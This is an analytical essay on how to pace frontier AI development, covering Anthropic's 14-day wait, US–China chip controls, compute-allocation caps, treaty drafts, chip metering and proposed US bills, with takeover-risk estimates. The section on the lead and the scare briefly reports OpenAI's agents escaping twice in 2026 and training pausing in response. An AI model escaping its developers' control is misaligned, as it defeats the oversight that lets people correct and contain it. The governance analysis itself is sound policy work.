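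Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, accepts that the 14-day promise is real but thinks it is absurdly small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop. Amodei's first essay sounded to him like an offer to slow to 50 km/h, and the second like an offer to slow only to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. The 14-day waits would then total 12 weeks, and Anthropic could keep working with its older models throughout.

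Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure other companies to adopt them too. To have that influence, it has to stay near the front, which also pushes the other companies to go faster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still so inadequate that the influence doesn't justify speeding up the race.

RogerDearnaley's defence of Anthropic makes it possible to see what the disagreement turns on. Suppose AI goes well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stays in the race and has a chance *w* of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

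0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 + 0.2*w*.

With three equal companies, *w* is one-third and the total is about 67%, compared with 60% if Anthropic quits, so staying looks better if Anthropic's presence doesn't affect how fast the others go. If the extra competition lowers everybody's chance of success by more than seven percentage points, the world is better off without Anthropic in the race. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raised the chance of catastrophe by 22 points. That doesn't show that Anthropic should quit, because Gan's companies are all equally careful and his numbers come from different assumptions. But it suggests that the usual defence of staying works only if adding another company does little to speed up the race.

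Lifland thinks neither companies nor a single country can make the risk very small by themselves. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He would then go as slowly as America could without losing and try to slow China down, which is the step Washington took first.

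### Washington and Beijing

The US government has acted more firmly on China than on pacing, the two halves of Amodei's September essay. Its November 2026 chip rule restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Amodei had asked for this restriction, although there is no sign that he caused it. On pacing, the White House has produced an Accord on Super Intelligence that, by Amodei's account, advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. States have passed most AI regulation, and Congress has not yet limited how fast a leading developer may advance.

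China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks that Stan took from the state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper also quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

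Xiang's objection describes the essay fairly, though a state newspaper has an obvious interest in promoting it. Opponents of the controls had predicted this objection. People will probably see a request to slow down as part of the competition when it comes from someone who is also trying to cut off their chips.

After the US government cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in January 2026, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Some bought it anyway, until Nvidia ended the sales.

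Refusing chips is odd for a country racing to build superintelligence. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would want every chip it could get, because having less compute now would put it months further behind. Beijing seems to care more about building up Huawei and ending China's dependence on American suppliers, which makes more sense in a longer race. The refusal also weakens any plan to offer China chips in exchange for restraint, at least if the chips are old ones.

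The American and Chinese governments nonetheless began a dialogue on superintelligence in September 2026, the month of a Chinese state visit to the United States. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules, the two governments agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

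So chip controls don't make every agreement impossible. But diplomats usually settle such texts well in advance, and three days is too short for the new rule to have helped or hurt. Minimum guardrails are also far less than what Lifland or the July signatories have in mind. An agreement on the pace of development or the size of each side's lead would be a harder test, because China would have to accept second place or America would have to give something up.

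### The lead or the scare

Defenders of the controls can argue that they worked, because America kept its lead and its companies had time to work on safety when they began to see real danger. Amodei explicitly measured his delay against the lead. RogerDearnaley suspects that the American companies relaxed a little in the autumn because their defences against distillation were making Chinese developers fall behind.

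The incidents explain the timing better than the length of the lead does. The lead was longest in May 2024, at about 14 months, and nobody slowed down then. OpenAI's agents escaped in July and again in September, and the company paused training each time. The employees published their letter a week after learning of the first escape. Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August, but a month later Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for changing course.

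Amodei's answer to that last point is that the models of 2024 were too weak to be worth slowing down for. If he is right, the lead may have been necessary but not sufficient, because it allowed companies to slow down but they had no reason to until the incidents. Testing this would require a scare in an industry where nobody was ahead. The closest case is OpenAI and Anthropic, which slowed down even though they were level with each other. A company without a lead over its closest rival will evidently give up a few weeks, but no company has yet given up a year.

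The controls also did not create the whole lead. By the earlier formula, letting China double its compute would have shortened the lead by about three months, which is all of it on the lowest 2026 estimate and less than half on the highest.

Anthropic's next decision will be more informative than its last one. In January it has to judge whether its security and alignment meet the higher standard it set, probably with a new OpenAI model out or on the way. If it waits longer without being prompted by a new incident, that will strengthen the case that a lead makes companies careful.

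## Designs for limits that would bind the leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to slow down and for how long. A binding limit has to hold even when they would rather go faster. The chip supply seems like a natural place to set such a limit, because every leading developer depends on the same few factories. But stopping deliveries of new chips would, on its own, slow the leaders less than one might expect.

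### A year without new chips

A freeze on chip deliveries does not affect the chips already running in data centres. Developers can keep training models on those chips, and better algorithms make them more useful every year.

A leader's effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from new chips and threefold from better algorithms. In a year without deliveries, it only triples. By the logarithmic formula used earlier for China's lag, the leader makes

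ln 3 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 44%

of a normal year's progress, and loses the other 56%, or 6.7 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress a little higher, at about 3.5-fold a year, which would reduce the loss to 6.3 months.

The table assumes that the laggard's computing power normally doubles each year. A laggard loses less if its chip supply was already growing slowly, or if it gets most of its progress by copying.

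| Developer | Normal yearly growth in chips | Yearly gain in efficiency | Progress lost in a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4-fold | 3-fold | 6.7 months |
| Laggard making its own improvements | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 months |
| Laggard catching up by copying | 2-fold | 27-fold | 2.1 months |

The 27-fold figure is the yearly rate implied by Gemma 3's match with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true rate is uncertain: the comparison with GPT-4 gave only threefold, while Aaron Scher suggests in a post listed on LessWrong's *Compute Governance* page that it might be 60-fold. Once the laggard reaches the leaders' level, it has nothing left to copy, and the second row of the table applies.

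The leader could lose more than 6.7 months, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If that relationship held at zero growth, a freeze would delay the leader by the entire year.

A leader could also lose much less, only 3.3 months, if it doubled its compute by outbidding other users. The five largest developers could all do this, because together they used less than half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Even if new chip sales had been banned then, the running stock could still have grown by between 25% and 67%, because 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold were probably not running yet.

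Universities and small companies would lose the most, so a freeze on chips has some of the same bias as the present controls.

Chip growth may slow even without a freeze, in which case a freeze would prevent less growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

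### A ceiling on research compute

A limit on how companies use their chips would also apply to the chips they already have. Many people who want to pace AI development have been vague about what such a limit would look like. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

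The most concrete design is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, have an outsider check the figures, and then limit the share that goes to making AI more capable.

The company begins by logging every job its chips run. Each entry records how many chip-hours the job used, who started it and what it was for, such as research, serving customers or monitoring for misuse. Research entries also point to the code and data involved, and to any AI agent that launched the job.

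The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use both AI systems and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job with any positive effect on capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains through jobs that aren't counted as capabilities work.

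The next step is a public report, which the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests publishing every two weeks. Each report would include an estimate of its own error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities work. The company would at first publish the figures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later somewhere with real legal liability for misreporting, such as its financial disclosures.

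Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version could withstand a company with a strong incentive to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. By the earlier formula, the difference is worth about seven weeks of progress.

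Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect with two invented disclosures. The figures are rounded.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Training on customers' conversations also counts as capabilities work, which raises the first column's total to 66%.

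They roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster. A simple calculation suggests that a year is plausible. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it regains its old amount of research compute after

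ln 4.4 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years,

or about 13 months. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate despite the cut, the delay would be only about seven months. The true figure depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a model of a tenfold cut posted on LessWrong, assumes that software improves in proportion to research effort, divided by a difficulty that rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. It probably understates the slowdown, because it never requires a developer to start training again from scratch, which is much more costly with fewer chips.

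Larsen and Dean themselves say that a year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They would use that time to establish a more durable international agreement.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows, because a company that doubles its chips doubles its allowance of research compute. By December 2025 figures, a 15% cap would leave OpenAI about 261,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research and SpaceXAI about 92,000. The order of the leaders would stay the same, and each would still want more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total amount of research compute over taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. A fixed cap would restrain the largest companies most and would not loosen as they grew. A freeze on new chips, combined with the 15% cap, would also keep each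 company's allowance from growing.

### Floors, waiting periods and risk limits

Three months before this proposal, the AI Futures Project published a looser set of options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A less drastic rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

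The company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from its safety share. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. If everything is public, a company that used its safety share for capabilities would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company may not run safety experiments on its best models if publishing them would reveal how the models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and allow some exceptions.

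Another option is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. This would slow development most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is also when development is most dangerous. A fixed compute cap gains most of its time early on, while models are weaker. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. It considers a combination ideal, because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would continue to slow it later.

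The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. In its illustration, this would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% chance of takeover would be an extraordinary risk for a regulator to accept. The project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are also much more subjective than counts of chip-hours, and companies would lobby the assessors.

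There is a case for taking compute for safety research from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits how much service customers may lose. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, taking compute only from customers lowers it to 14%.

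These results depend on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which nobody knows. They also suggest that it matters where the freed compute goes. Larsen and Dean's example sends most of it to customers, while in Gan's model, taking compute for safety from customers often requires the least sacrifice. But a 51% chance of catastrophe would not justify leaving the pace of capabilities research unrestricted.

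A government would need to know what the chips were doing, whichever rule it chose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that don't mention compute, such as a waiting period, require audited disclosure, because an auditor has to account for all of a company's chips before anyone can trust what it says about some of them. Disclosure would also help companies that want to slow down voluntarily, since their competitors could check that they had.

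### Would a domestic cap help China?

An American cap would not apply to Chinese developers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can take that risk because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the work of researchers, a country with more chips can do research faster.

However, a cap that only American companies followed would erase much of that advantage. Suppose both countries now devote 66% of their compute to capabilities research. If American companies cut their share to 15% and Chinese companies don't, the American advantage in research compute falls from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1. By the earlier formula, the American lead shrinks from nearly 11 months to about three and a half.

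Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American leaders split all the American compute equally, each would start with three times as much as the pooled Chinese project. Under the cap, each would have only about 0.7 times as much for research as the Chinese project. Forcing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others to work together would be difficult, but the Chinese government could probably do it more easily than Washington could merge OpenAI and Anthropic.

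The AI Futures Project replies that pacing American developers would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This probably explains why Chinese developers would slow down as they approached the American frontier, but not why they would stop there. A developer with enough chips and good researchers can continue without a model to copy.

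Strict chip controls would help here. If ending smuggling eventually raised the American advantage to 31 to 1, the same cap would leave a research compute advantage of about 7 to 1, or a lead of about nine months. The controls would then protect a slowdown that American law already required. This is a better argument for the controls than the hope that companies will use a longer lead carefully, but it depends on a cap that doesn't exist.

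### Agreements between countries

Larsen and Dean name two international plans that could follow their year of delay. The stricter one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Its draft agreement, first published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing models.

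The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took an estimated 27 times the upper limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to register them and keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use.

The draft has to cover existing chips because a restriction on new ones would not limit what developers can do with those they already have. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. The computing power OpenAI had in December 2025 could reach it in less than half an hour.

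The limit also gets looser as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet after three years. At Scher's 60-fold rate, it would take about ten months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. This is the hardest part to enforce because a few people can do such research without a large building. The draft relies on inspection and legal penalties, and allows members to shut down an undeclared data centre by force as a last resort.

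The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to the chips. In the summary by the research group Forethought, the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but go on building data centres. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips could help researchers make AI safer, but they become dangerous if the deal breaks down. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, each tenfold increase in compute would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, which gives

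5 × 5 = 25

times the speed by 2033, and about 600 times by 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year might take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

MIRI's draft is less exposed to this danger because it restricts software and the use of chips together. But it gives up much more of the commercial value of AI, and governments may find it harder to accept. Plan A's supporters don't expect governments to adopt it as written either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and deliberately a bit optimistic.

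Either agreement requires each country to check on the other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify, now or in the near future, how much compute there is and how its owners allocate it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine hardware, as inspectors do in nuclear power plants. Both papers address the technical half of the problem.

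The political half looks harder. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as an assurance dilemma, in which two countries might both want a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it. Better verification would address Vance's concern, but it would not help if either government simply wanted to win. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expresses doubt that the current talks will produce mutual limits on capabilities. It contrasts a narrower proposal for managing crises with Chris McGuire's hope for an agreement that constrains China's AI and modestly constrains America's.

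Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to reward participation. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Within each country, a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. These conditions could apply to leaders as well as laggards.

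A certified system would probably bind the leading American developers only if the American government wanted it to. American companies are importers too, so in principle Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could apply the condition to them and refuse to supply OpenAI. But all three rely on the United States for military protection, and Washington already uses its foreign direct product rule to restrict whom their companies may supply.

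### Checks built into the chips

Hardware could make some of these rules cheaper to enforce. The best-known idea is a location check, which the Chip Security Act would require for exported chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

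If a chip's reply reaches the server in ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so over fibre the maximum is about 1,000 kilometres. A ten-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would therefore show that the chip is not in Beijing.

Location checks help against smuggling but do not show what a chip is doing. A usage limit would do more, since the chip could count its operations and stop after a set number unless it received a new signed licence from a regulator. Another version would restrict how fast chips can exchange data, so that a small group could run finished models but thousands could not easily train a new one together. These designs would bind the leaders, although counting operations is not enough by itself to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

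Tools for catching smugglers could still provide part of the foundation for such limits. Belfield's plan begins with a unique identity for every advanced chip and a registry of owners, followed by random audits. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips and look for late replies, which might mean the chips are busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors who visit a data centre to check for missing chips could check its usage reports on the same trip. Location checks and registries would give a regulator the list of chips and the way to recognise each one that a compute cap also needs, but no power over a registered owner who stays in the right country.

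Millions of chips without such features are already running. But total computing power is growing so fast that if every new chip had a meter, metered chips would provide about 70% of it after one year and 91% after two. A freeze on new chips would stop that share from growing. A government that expected to need hardware limits would do better to require them while chips are still selling quickly.

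If a regulator can shut off chips through a meter, a hacker or a future government could too. The feature that lets the US government stop a runaway training run in Texas would also let it turn off a hospital's chips in Brazil. Foreign buyers will know this, and it would give them another reason to buy from Huawei.

### Bills that would reach the leaders

Congress has begun to consider limits on frontier developers themselves. In mid-September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate efforts: an AI kill switch bill that John Kennedy planned to introduce, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators said none of them was advancing. The next day, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI,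 2026), the groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow.

Three proposals with more detail followed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

The proposed bills differ in how far they reach inside a company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would limit the leaders' releases but not the models they use only internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release.

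The SAFE draft also contains the only provision in the three bills aimed directly at the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure, so the provision could support a cap like Larsen and Dean's. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

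Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their AI safety bill in November and the draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes theirs the only bipartisan bill of the three. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", along with civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the leaders' effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, it will grow about 40-fold in that time.

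A more gradual approach would set the conditions for limits in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for automated AI research that carries severe risks. Once a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid slowing research if the danger never appeared, but it would depend on setting the thresholds correctly and noticing in time that a company had crossed one.

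These limits may never be adopted, because the government with the most control over chips is also home to the leading developers. It collects taxes from them, relies on them for military and intelligence work, and answers to voters who own their shares. The developers also lobby. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen far short of either threshold.

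Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has long argued that being a leader gives it influence in Washington that it can use for safety. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as sensible policies, but the episode is some evidence that this influence also serves the company's business.

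Still, the government has acted against leading developers when it was alarmed enough, as with the Mythos letter. Hashim and his colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. With their access, those auditors could also verify compute disclosures. A poll commissioned by Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

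A government strong enough to restrain the leading developers could abuse its power. A regulator that decides whether each model is safe enough has much the same discretion as the Commerce Secretary had over Mythos, and could favour companies that please the president. International plans to gather the world's chips into a few guarded sites, or Belfield's idea of a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, would concentrate power even further.

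The AI Futures Project argues that a compute cap is safer in this respect because a single percentage applies to every frontier company, so officials can't use it to punish one they dislike. That is a good reason to prefer simple rules, but it holds only if officials don't control which companies count as frontier or which research counts as capabilities work. Even without a cap, the leaders are concentrating power by outbidding everyone else for compute.
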